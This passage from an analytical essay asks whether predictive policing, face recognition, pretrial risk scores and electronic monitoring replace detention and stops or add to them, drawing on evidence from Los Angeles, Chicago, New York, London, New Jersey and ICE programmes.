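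I see another problem with the 7.4%. The researchers randomised the maps but not the amount of patrolling, which depended on how much free time officers had. Officers have less free time on days with a lot of crime, so patrol time and crime would move in opposite directions even if patrols had no effect. Mohler and Brantingham also co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors sat on its board of advisers. RAND, a research organisation with no such stake, ran a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

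Even a solid fall in crime would not show whether officers stopped fewer innocent people. The closest evidence comes from Brantingham and colleagues, who counted arrests in the Los Angeles trial. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the software chose them, but across whole divisions arrests stayed level in two and fell slightly in the third. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not change significantly. This is mildly good news, since officers seem to have moved their arrests to different streets instead of making more. But the department made only about 24,000 arrests a year in 1.5 million contacts with the public. Nearly all stops of innocent people are among the other 98% of contacts, which the researchers did not count.

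The inspector general's review suggests that the programmes changed patrols less than either side of the debate assumed. In a typical LASER zone, officers recorded about one self-initiated activity a day, such as a stop or an extra patrol, lasting 30 minutes on average. Up to a third of the time the department credited to the zones came from police cars parked at its own buildings. LASER also had a list of "chronic offenders", who got points for gang membership, past violence and each recent street encounter that officers linked to a gun. A stop could raise someone's score and make another stop more likely, but police had few if any contacts with most people on the list.

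The Los Angeles Police Department dropped LASER's zones in April 2019 and PredPol a year later. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief blamed the COVID-19 budget crisis for the end of PredPol, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited its own campaign. Neither explanation involves any finding about stops.

### Listing people in Chicago

In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those at high risk of gun violence, as victims or offenders. The first version of the model behind the list relied on research showing that murder tends to cluster in social networks. It counted how many of the people arrested with someone later became murder victims, and added similar links one step further away. Police headquarters sent the names to district commanders with almost no guidance on what to do about them.

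Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Police refused to put people on the list at random, but some people with high scores had been left off it. The researchers drew a comparison group from these people and weighted it to match the listed group's scores, ages and arrest records.

Over the next year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or murdered than the comparison group. They were about 50% more likely to have a contact card, which officers fill in after a street encounter, though officers may just have recorded more of their encounters with people on the list. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this comes from only 9 arrests against 5. Police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after shootings. Only 3 of the city's 405 murder victims that year were on it.

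Here the tool seems to have added stops. It could also have replaced some if officers stopped fewer unlisted people, but Saunders and colleagues did not measure that. Listed people averaged 8.6 contact cards each, fewer than 3,700 in total. Even if each of these encounters had replaced a stop of someone else, the change would have been tiny in a city of 2.7 million.

The programme then grew far beyond the original 426. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Police scored everyone they had arrested in a four-year period, even for a minor offence, but not gunshot victims who had never been arrested. They didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates,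 but police had confirmed only 16% as gang members.

Police used the scores to choose people for visits that offered social services, but a visit could expose someone to harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had never been convicted of a crime. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to pick targets for raids. This was net-widening on a large scale, at least in the number of people scored. Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it.

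### What reduced stops in New York

New York is a better place to test whether analytic tools cause police to make fewer indiscriminate stops, because police there largely gave up the practice while also acquiring such tools. The figures below come from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which counts a person as innocent if the stop led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

| Year | Recorded stops | Stops leading to an arrest or summons | Success rate |
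|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 685,724 | 80,396 | 12% |
| 2012 | 532,911 | 59,267 | 11% |
| 2013 | 191,851 | 22,599 | 12% |
| 2014 | 45,787 | 8,043 | 18% |
| 2015 | 22,565 | 4,212 | 19% |

Recorded stops fell by 97% in four years. Legal and political pressure came at the right time to explain the drop. In 2007 the police released figures showing more than 500,000 stops in 2006, over five times as many as in 2002. The NYCLU then published quarterly reports that kept the issue in the news. It sued over stops at private apartment buildings in 2012, and in January 2013 a federal court found widespread constitutional violations. A broader ruling against the city's stops followed in August. That November, New Yorkers elected Bill de Blasio, whose platform included reforming the practice, as mayor.

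The timing of the technology fits the fall in stops less well. The New York City Police Department began serious work on its Domain Awareness System, which links cameras, sensors and databases, in 2008 (Levine, Tisch and colleagues, 2017, *The New York City Police Department's Domain Awareness System*). Stops were still at record levels in 2011. The Brennan Center (2021), a legal research institute, says the system reached every precinct in 2013 and dates the first predictive algorithms to the same year. But documents the Brennan Center obtained in court show that the department was still comparing three commercial prediction products in spring 2016, before it decided to build its own. Patternizr, its software for linking related crimes, followed in December 2016, according to StateScoop. By then, nearly all of the fall in stops had happened.

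That leaves 2013 and 2014, when the new system and the court rulings overlapped. The last two columns of the table help to separate their effects. The number of stops that led to an arrest or summons fell by 95%. If better information had replaced indiscriminate stops, that number should have stayed about the same while total stops fell. The share of stops that led to an arrest or summons did rise, from 12% to 19%, but one would expect that if officers who had to justify their stops gave up the weakest ones first. Analytic tools may have helped detectives catch people in other ways, and so made the change easier for commanders to accept, but they did not make stops precise enough to explain why there were so many fewer of them.

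The later rise in stops also counts against the idea that these tools replace them. Stops reached a low of 8,947 in 2021, then nearly tripled by 2024 under Mayor Eric Adams, according to New York Focus's *NYPD Stop-and-Frisks Soared in 2024* (2025). The police had more technology in those years than ever before.

Part of the recorded fall in stops was not real, because officers did not report every stop. Denerstein (2026), the independent monitor who oversees the department's reforms for the court, reported in the *Twenty-Eighth Report of the Independent Monitor* that officers had filed no report for 31% of the stops that auditors identified in early 2025. The share was 18% by the end of the year, according to the *Monitor's 32nd Report* (NYPD Monitor, 2026). Neither figure includes stops that officers made with their body cameras off. But even if officers had recorded only one stop in ten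 in 2015, the true total would have been about 226,000, two-thirds below the recorded figure for 2011.

It is harder to rule out that police pressure moved to other kinds of encounters. Until July 2024, the department had to publish figures only for stops that legally require reasonable suspicion, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. Most other investigative encounters went unreported, so officers could question people without adding to the official count. The NYCLU also found that vehicle searches rose by 83% in 2024. Some of the pressure on pedestrians may have moved to drivers, but this rise came a decade after the large fall in stops and so cannot explain it.

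### Live face recognition in Britain

British police have scanned millions of faces in the street, and the results are much more precise than any predictive policing forecast. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) usually places cameras on vans and compares passers-by with a watchlist. From October 2025 it also tried fixed cameras on lampposts in the borough of Croydon. The British Transport Police ran their own trial at London railway stations.

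| Force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Met, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, trial ending September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The 2025 totals are from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and the false alerts are from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers Croydon, and Carter (2026) reported the outcome at the stations in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. Outside London, Sussex Police had 61 alerts from about 180,000 faces and judged all 61 correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed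 to murder rate drop*.

The Met made 1,010 arrests using face recognition in 2025 and had 12 false alerts, so at most about 1 alert in 85 was wrong. In New York in 2011, 88% of the people police stopped were innocent. An officer who approached people only after an alert would bother very few innocent people.

But British officers use alerts and searches for different purposes. To search someone in the street, an officer normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is carrying, for example, drugs, a weapon or stolen goods. A watchlist contains people police already want to find, and a match is not evidence that someone is carrying any of these things. Without the cameras, police would probably look for most wanted people at home or find them when they next got into trouble. Live face recognition may therefore replace home visits more often than it replaces searches.

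The Met carries out on the order of 100,000 stop-and-searches a year. If each of the 1,010 arrests from face recognition in 2025 had spared ten people a search, the Met would have made about 10,000 fewer searches, a tenth of the total. One could test this by comparing how searches changed in boroughs where the face recognition vans came often and in boroughs where they rarely came. The number of arrests doesn't show whether searches fell, because the Met could make more arrests without searching fewer people.

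Face scans could reduce total harm even if they replaced relatively few searches. If 3.5 million scans spared people 10,000 searches, total harm would fall as long as a search is more than 350 times as bad as a scan. I think that is plausible if police delete the image of anyone who doesn't match, since a search means a stranger going through your clothes in public. If the scans don't replace any searches, all the harm they do is additional. The British Transport Police scanned half a million travellers and arrested no one, so their trial can hardly have spared anyone a search.

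The few errors may not be spread evenly across ethnic groups. In the Met's report on the year to September 2025, eight of the ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's view that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether they were depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in 18, and if a quarter were, about one time in 2,400. Ten alerts are too few to show how large any bias is, but the Met's answer is not reassuring without the ethnic mix of the people it scanned.

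### Catching offenders is a separate benefit

The Metropolitan Police defends the cameras mainly by pointing to offenders caught and crimes prevented. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In Croydon, the force reported that crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The cameras did lead to arrests, but they may not explain the fall in crime, because crime may also have fallen in boroughs without them.

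Evidence from the United States is a little stronger. In a 2024 study comparing American cities over more than two decades, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that police use of face recognition was associated with lower rates of serious violence and murder, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. The study cannot prove that face recognition caused the difference, because cities that choose to adopt it may also be improving their policing in other ways.

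A fall in violence would be a good reason to use face recognition, even if police kept stopping just as many innocent people. But its supporters would then need to argue that catching criminals justifies the scanning, rather than that scanning spares people from searches.

### When the match is wrong

Searching stored images after a crime carries a greater risk of wrongful arrest than using live cameras does. An officer responding to a live alert can compare the person's face with the stored image or ask for identification. A database search gives a detective a list of faces that resemble the culprit, even if the culprit is not in the database. Some innocent people on the list will closely resemble the culprit, so a witness may well pick one of them out of a line-up.

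Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for stealing watches. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to footage from the shop. A security contractor who had seen only the footage then chose him from a set of photographs, and police held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch cited a wrongful arrest in Britain when it urged the Met in June 2026 to stop using live face recognition cameras until Parliament legislates.

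Wrongful arrests based on face recognition in America have mostly come to light because the victim sued or spoke to a reporter, and no national body keeps an official count. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches police ran. Mistaken witnesses put innocent people in jail long before face recognition, which could in principle reduce wrongful arrests overall by clearing people whom a witness has wrongly picked out. That would require detectives to count a poor match in a suspect's favour, which the Norfolk detectives in the Moore-Bosko case didn't do even when DNA failed to match their suspects.

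### Scanning faces on American streets

American immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with government photographs, including those taken at border crossings, to find the person's name and immigration status. The Department of Homeland Security presents the app as an accurate way to identify people. If so, it should prevent mistaken detentions, because a citizen without papers could prove her status in seconds instead of being held overnight.

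That could happen, but agents use the app after they have stopped someone, so it cannot replace the stop. By making each check quicker, it may encourage agents to stop more people because of their appearance or accent, which would be a scale effect.

Mobile Fortify can prevent mistaken detention only if agents believe evidence in a person's favour. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that immigration officials had told his committee they treated an apparent match as definitive. According to Thompson, an agent could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified its owner as a foreigner. An agent who did so could detain a citizen he would have released without the scan. According to court testimony in an Oregon case, agents scanned the same woman twice and the app gave two different names, both wrong.

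Testing the department's account would require knowing how many people agents released because of a scan, how many they detained because of a false match, and how many stops they made before and after getting the app. If agents made more stops, they could detain more people by mistake even if the rate of mistaken detention fell.

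## Do risk scores and electronic monitoring replace detention?

Predictive policing software can lead officers to stop more people, but a bail judge deals only with people police have already arrested. She either releases a defendant or jails him until trial, so a tool that persuades her to release more defendants should replace detention directly.

Many American courts use cash bail to decide who stays in jail before trial. The judge sets a sum of money, and the defendant goes home if he can pay it. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019) that even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job or a home, and that a defendant facing months inside may plead guilty to a crime he did not commit. In 2012, 12% of the people in New Jersey's jails were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500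 or less. More dangerous defendants could go free if they had the money.

Reformers needed another way to decide whom to detain, and according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, many places turned to risk scores. A pretrial risk score statistically estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed, uses nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for committing a new crime, and also flags people with a raised risk of violence.

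The assessment ranks people fairly well. According to New Jersey Courts, 11% to 13% of defendants released between 2021 and 2023 with the lowest score for new crime faced a new charge while awaiting trial, compared with 58% to 66% of those with the highest. But a ranking does not determine how many people go to jail. Suppose 600 of 1,000 defendants have low scores, 300 have medium scores and 100 have high ones. A court would jail 100 people if it detained only the high scorers and 400 if it also detained the medium scorers.

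*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of what such predictions could achieve. The researchers trained an algorithm on New York City cases and calculated that it could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime, because it would choose more accurately whom to detain. Their calculation assumes that judges follow the algorithm.

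### Scores that judges could ignore

In June 2011 a new law in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision. They had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without bail money unless they gave a reason not to. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the change. She calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have gone home at once without paying, but only about 29% did.

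Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose by only about four percentage points. Some defendants who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway. The effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames the way judges get and keep their jobs. An elected judge may lose her seat if someone she released commits a murder, but if she jails a man who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody will find out. Her position is like that of the police officer described earlier, except that for her, releasing someone is the choice that risks scandal.

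The Kentucky law also changed drug penalties and the handling of minor arrests, so comparing the years before and after it cannot isolate the effect of the scores. Albright was able to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the risk predictions, because Kentucky judges saw the same predictions throughout 2011 to 2013 while the recommendations attached to them changed. Albright found that the recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions. This makes sense if judges worry about blame, because they can point to the recommendation when a release goes wrong.

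A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the score more directly. Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment only in randomly chosen cases. The assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The trial covered only one county, but its design is better than a before-and-after comparison, and the result suggests that providing a score alone has little effect.

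Virginia tried risk scores at a later stage, when judges sentence people for crimes such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk offenders from prison. Judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to lower prison numbers, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

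The scores did affect sentences. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Displacement was therefore about zero, even though some offenders avoided prison. They also found that judges used the scores less over time.

Virginia's judges tended to depart from the recommendations by being lenient with young defendants, whose youth raised their scores because young people reoffend more often. I don't think this was simply a mistake. Courts have long treated a nineteen-year-old as less blameworthy than a forty-year-old, so a judge who overrides a score that predicts only future crime may be weighing blame, which the designers left out. But this leniency weakens the argument that risk scores replace detention, because reformers promised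 a fall in prison numbers on the assumption that judges would not override the scores in this way.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), which draws on interviews with judges, similarly found that judges used the scores selectively at pretrial hearings. If a judge cites the score only when she already agrees with it, the score cannot get many people out of jail, though it may make her decisions look more objective.

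### New Jersey changed the law as well

On 1 January 2017 New Jersey introduced the Public Safety Assessment together with a near-ban on cash bail. The reform also set a 48-hour deadline for a first decision on release, created a monitoring service for released defendants and put time limits on prosecutions. An amendment to the state constitution let judges detain someone without bail, but only if a prosecutor asks for it. In 2017 judges set bail as an initial condition of release only three times.

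Anderson and colleagues analyzed about 1.8 million arrests between 2009 and 2017 using an interrupted time series, which projects the pre-reform trend forward and compares it with what happened. Police made fewer minor arrests after the reform, which would have distorted the comparison, so the main results cover only indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies. Among defendants facing these charges, 7.3% were still in custody after their detention hearings, compared with the 21.9% predicted from the pre-reform trend.

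That two-thirds fall overstates the change in time spent in jail, because the prediction counts people who had not yet paid bail at their first hearing, some of whom would have paid later. A better measure is the share who spent at least 30 days in jail after an arrest in July 2017, which was 8.5% instead of a predicted 13.1%. This fall of about a third is still far larger than any in Kentucky or Virginia. More people spent a short time in jail, because defendants charged on a warrant could no longer avoid it by paying bail at the police station.

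*Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*, from New Jersey Courts, gives the number of people awaiting trial in the state's jails over a longer period.

| Date | People in jail awaiting trial |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2015 | 9,235 |
| 31 December 2016 | 7,271 |
| 30 June 2019 | 4,997 |
| 30 June 2020 | 4,625 |
| 30 June 2022 | 6,836 |
| 30 June 2025 | 6,661 |

Nearly half of the fall between 2015 and 2019 happened before the reform took effect. Some counties tested parts of it during 2016, and judges and police were training for it, so they may have changed their habits early. Newark's police were also cutting back on street stops under an agreement with the federal government. Most of the state was not yet using the score, so it can explain little of the 2016 decline.

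After 2020 the jail population rose by 44%, although judges were using the same score. New Jersey Courts blame the pandemic, which halted jury trials and left people waiting longer. Of the defendants charged in 2017, 78% had their cases resolved by October of the following year, compared with 47% of those charged in 2023. In June 2025 there were still 8% fewer people awaiting trial in jail than just before the reform. The backlog would have raised the jail population under cash bail too, so that figure probably understates how many people the reform was still keeping out of jail.

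The drop in the number of people jailed on low bail is one part of the reform that has clearly lasted. In one-day counts from 2020 to 2024, fewer than 100 inmates were in jail on bail of $2,500 or less, compared with 1,547 in 2012. Their share of all inmates never exceeded 1.2% in the 2020 to 2024 counts.

Nobody can fully separate the score's effect from that of New Jersey's other reforms, because they all started on the same day, but some evidence suggests that the rules mattered more. Police use the score when deciding whether to seek a warrant, which means a jail booking, or issue a summons, which lets the person go home. In May 2017 the attorney general lowered the minimum score for seeking a warrant from 4 to 3. Warrants then rose back towards their old level, and Anderson and colleagues think the lower cut-off may be why. If so, a rule change sent more people to jail even though the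 scoring stayed the same.

Detention rates also vary widely between counties. In the first half of 2025, judges ordered detention for 3% of all defendants charged in Hunterdon County and 19% in Cape May. Differences in crime must explain part of the gap, but local policy probably matters too, since prosecutors asked for detention in 20% of warrant cases in Hunterdon and 67% in Cape May.

Illinois is a better test of what a change of law can do without a score. It abolished cash bail in September 2023 and did not require judges to use a risk assessment. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that over the first year the pretrial jail population fell by about 14% in Chicago's Cook County and other urban counties, and by about 25% in rural ones. The test is imperfect because many Illinois courts were already using scores. Still, the result fits the view that ending cash bail caused much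 of the drop in New Jersey. Kentucky's judges could ignore a recommendation and set bail as before, whereas New Jersey's had to release a defendant unless a prosecutor made a case for holding him.

A risk score may have helped New Jersey pass its law by making legislators and prosecutors who feared releasing dangerous people more willing to end cash bail, since they had something to replace it. That would be a real contribution, although studies of jail numbers could not detect it. The sweeping machine similarly made it easier to ban the use of boys to climb and clean chimneys.

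Replacing detention also does not seem to have caused many more defendants to miss court. Appearance rates were between 89% and 91% in the first three years of the reform and have stayed above 90% since. Rearrest figures are less reassuring, as the share of released defendants charged with a new indictable offence rose from just under 14% in 2017 to 2019 to about 20% in 2020 to 2022, then fell to 17.6% in 2023. Defendants were waiting longer for trial in those years, which gave them more time to be rearrested, so the rise does not show that they were rearrested at a higher rate per month of release.

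### Tags that replaced prison

Electronic monitoring gives judges an option between jail and freedom. The simplest ankle tag sends a radio signal to a box in the wearer's home and raises an alarm if he is out after curfew. A GPS tag records his location all day. Some agencies instead require him to photograph himself at set times with a phone app, which compares his face with a stored picture and records where he is.

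Researchers have good evidence that some people do better on an electronic tag than in prison. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because judges give tags to offenders who look less likely to reoffend. The best studies instead compare similar offenders who were tagged or imprisoned more or less by chance.

| Place | Source of the chance difference | Effect of a tag compared with prison |
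|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, Argentina | Random assignment to strict or lenient judges | Rearrests 11 to 16 points lower |
| New South Wales, Australia | Nearly random assignment to judges | Reoffending 16 points lower after two years |
| France | Some courts got tags earlier than others | Reconvictions 6 to 7 points lower after five years |

In Argentina, Di Tella and Schargrodsky's *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2009) found that police rearrested 22% of former prisoners and 13% of people who had worn a tag. The larger estimate in the table, from the Inter-American Development Bank's *Electronic Monitoring Program in the Province of Buenos Aires*, adjusts for how judges chose whom to tag. In the French study, *Better at home than in prison*, Anaïs Henneguelle, Benjamin Monnery and Annie Kensey warn that Argentina's prisons are unusually harsh. Almost any alternative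 might be better than time in one, and the benefit was smaller in France.

The Australian estimate comes from *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, a study of non-violent offenders by Jenny Williams and Don Weatherburn. They found a much larger effect among people under 30, at 43 percentage points, and significant reductions in reoffending lasted eight years. Perhaps young people have more to lose from time in prison, such as a first job, and may learn more there from older criminals.

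These studies measure the effects of replacing prison with an electronic tag, but not how often tags replace prison. They compare people whom one judge would tag and another would imprison, so they leave out anyone both judges would have sent home without a tag.

The law in New South Wales guarded against net-widening. A court could let an offender serve a sentence at home only after imposing a prison sentence, so almost every tag should have replaced a prison term. A judge could still impose a prison sentence because she knew a tag was available, but that is harder to justify than adding a tag to a fine. French judges could likewise convert short prison sentences to tagging. In Britain's early-release scheme, prisoners leave early wearing a tag, so the tag replaces the last part of their prison term.

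The electronic monitoring programme in Buenos Aires province did the opposite of net-widening. It eventually took only people awaiting a final sentence, and judges could assign it to people accused of any crime, including rape or murder. Such defendants would otherwise almost certainly have been in jail. The programme was also politically risky, and the province interrupted it after a man on monitoring murdered a family in 2008. Di Tella and Schargrodsky argue in *A note on electronic monitoring and some challenges to its implementation* that its benefits outweighed its costs but were hard for the public to see, because the crimes that former prisoners did not commit never reached the newspapers.

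A programme that tags only low-risk people avoids this danger, but those are the people most likely to have been released anyway. Officials therefore have a political reason to choose the kind of programme that replaces the least detention.

### Tags on people who would have gone home

In the United States, electronic tags seem to have added to detention more than they replaced it. The Pew Charitable Trusts counted about 53,000 people wearing tracking devices in 2005 and more than 125,000 in 2015. Prisons and jails held about 2.2 million people in both years. If each extra tag had replaced a cell, the number of inmates should have fallen by about 70,000, or 3%, all else being equal. Changes in crime and sentencing could easily mask a drop that small, so the totals neither prove nor rule out replacement. France's totals are also inconclusive. Its prison population passed 80,000 for the first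 time in 2024, though its courts had used tags widely for years.

Supervision can spread widely when a court stops using bail, as it has in New Jersey. In the first half of 2025, judges there sent 68% of defendants charged on a warrant home under some form of monitoring and released only 9% on a simple promise to return. Most of the monitored defendants had to report by phone or in person, and just 748 of 13,251 were at the strictest level, which can include a GPS tag or home confinement. Under the old system, defendants who could pay bail often went home without having to report to anyone, so the reform saved them money but added a burden. A weekly phone call is clearly better for defendants who would have stayed in jail because they were poor.

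Supervision reduces harm overall only if enough of the people supervised would otherwise be detained. If a day in jail is ten times as bad as a day on a GPS tag, at least one in ten people tagged must be someone who would otherwise be in jail for tagging to break even. A monthly phone call is so much milder that one in several hundred might be enough. Officials who want to replace detention without doing much harm to people who would have been free anyway should therefore prefer the lightest supervision that works, but American immigration enforcement has recently moved toward heavier forms.

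### Immigration monitoring as a test

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) calls its monitoring programmes "Alternatives to Detention". They use ankle monitors and SmartLINK, a phone app with face checks, to monitor people who live in the community while their immigration cases are pending. SmartLINK checks the faces of people already enrolled, whereas agents use Mobile Fortify to scan strangers. The programmes' name implies that monitoring replaces detention, and ICE publishes figures for both.

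The table combines counts from TRAC, a research group that collects government records, with other counts of ankle monitors. The sources cover different dates, so some cells are empty.

| Date | Everyone monitored | On ankle monitors | Held in detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 377,980 | | |
| March 2023 | 281,613 | 4,874 | nearly 30,000 |
| December 2024 | | | 38,728 |
| Early 2025 | | 20,012 | |
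| February 2026 | 179,991 | | about 68,300 |
| April 2026 | 180,701 | | |
| July 2026 | | 53,192 | |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are in a TRAC update that LexisNexis (2023) republished, and the detention count for December 2024 is in Punjab Outlook's *Increased ATD Enrollment in Some ICE Offices, Decreases in Others*. The February totals come from TRAC (2026), and the April total also comes from TRAC. *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026) has the two latest counts of ankle monitors.

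Even in the Biden years, which offer the best case for replacement, monitoring can have kept very few people out of detention, because ICE had no room to hold them. The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring* reported that detention had fallen while the number of people on monitoring had grown to at least 316,700. Even if ICE could have detained as many people in March 2023 as it did in February 2026, it would have held about 38,000 more, or 14% of the people then on monitoring.

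At a displacement rate of 14%, monitoring would reduce harm if a day in detention were more than about seven times as bad as a day on monitoring. Detention seems likely to be that much worse than the phone app, which most people on monitoring had at the time. But 14% is a ceiling, and the true rate could be close to zero. The number of people on monitoring fell by 96,000 between December 2022 and March 2023, while the number in detention stayed below 30,000. Nearly all the people who left the programme must therefore have gone somewhere other than a detention centre.

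The number of people on electronic monitoring was almost flat in early 2026, at about 180,000, but the number in detention rose by 76% between December 2024 and February 2026. There were more than nine people on monitoring for every person in detention in March 2023, and fewer than three in February 2026. ICE also moved many of the people it monitors onto ankle monitors, its harshest device, and the number wearing them more than doubled between early 2025 and July 2026. *ICE ankle monitor use jumped 76% in one year* (Shakur, 2026) describes a family in Springfield, Ohio, who believe the stress of wearing one contributed to the death of their 20-year-old son.

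None of this proves that monitoring increases detention. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE $45 billion to expand detention, and the government wanted more deportations, so detention would probably have risen regardless of monitoring. It might have risen faster without monitoring. The totals for detention and monitoring also don't show who moved from one to the other. Ankle monitors may allow some people to leave detention earlier and make others, who wear them at home, easier to find and detain later. Researchers would have to follow individuals to distinguish these effects.

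ICE's published detention figures also have gaps. *Unreported Detention* (Bjork-James, 2026) compares these figures, which cover 220 facilities, with daily records from every facility that reports a count, which researchers obtained through a freedom of information request. If ICE holds more people in facilities missing from its published tables, those tables will understate detention, and some of the apparent replacement of detention will be people moved to unlisted facilities.

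It is hard to establish what ICE would have done without electronic monitoring, even for a single group. In late July 2026 the government ordered hundreds of Haitians in Ohio to report to an office in Cincinnati. They had been living in the country legally under Temporary Protected Status, which the government was ending for Haitians. Kocher reports that many left wearing ankle monitors. This was net-widening if ICE would otherwise have left them alone, but it spared them detention if ICE would have detained them once their protection ended. A class action that two legal organisations filed in June challenges the internal memo behind ICE's wide use of the devices, and its lawyers object that ICE is tracking people it has never detained.

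Terpstra (2026) reports in *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* that the switch from the cheap phone app to GPS monitors is bringing significant revenue to the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. The company earns money from both detention and ankle monitors, so it does best when the government pays for more of both.

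## Does digital surveillance make governments less violent?

ICE mostly puts ankle monitors on people whose names it already has. Authoritarian governments also use surveillance to find opponents they do not yet know about, by reading messages, tracking phones and matching faces on street cameras. The hopeful view is that a ruler who can find the few people organising a protest has no need to terrorise everyone else, so massacres and mass arrests should become rarer as surveillance spreads. This argument comes mostly from scholars trying to explain why dictatorships seem to have become less violent. Rulers seldom make it, since they would have to admit to the violence.

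### From terror to manipulation

In the best-known account, *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators stay in power by convincing most people that they are competent, whereas Stalin or Mao relied on fear. These dictators bribe or quietly censor the media, hold elections they can manipulate, and harass a few critics instead of jailing thousands. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, an aide suggested death threats against a television magnate. The intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, instead had the magnate's citizenship taken away, so he lost his station under rules against foreign ownership of the media.

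To test whether violence had fallen, Guriev and Treisman collected data on rulers who came to power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years.

| Share of rulers who | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| Held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| Held more than 100 political prisoners in their worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
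| Faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Human rights groups report abuses more thoroughly than they used to, so the true fall in violence may be larger than the recorded one. But newer dictators try harder to hide violence, and torture is easier to hide than a killing. That may be why torture allegations fell least in relative terms. The smaller fall also fits Rejali's argument that torturers under scrutiny switch to methods that leave no marks.

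Surveillance is a weak explanation for much of the decline in state violence. Holding large numbers of political prisoners was already becoming less common among rulers who took power after the 1970s, and China did not finish the first phase of its national police surveillance network until 2005. Guriev and Treisman mainly credit the spread of higher education, which makes people harder to control by crude force. They also mention the human rights movement and new technology that makes violence more damaging to a ruler when people can see it. Bystanders filming beatings on their phones may therefore have done more to restrain police than government cameras.

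Rulers also have selfish reasons to avoid killing. Among those who left office, 36% of rulers with no recorded political killings were in exile, in prison or dead within a year, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman do not claim that the killings caused the difference, but a dictator who noticed it would have a reason to look for other methods. In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) describe a dictator who can spend money on propaganda, on censorship, on buying off the educated elite or on police to put down an uprising.

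A ruler who has relied on less violent methods can also return to open repression. Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt. Russia, which was cited in 2019 as one of the main examples of less violent rule, has since given long prison sentences to people who criticised its war in Ukraine.

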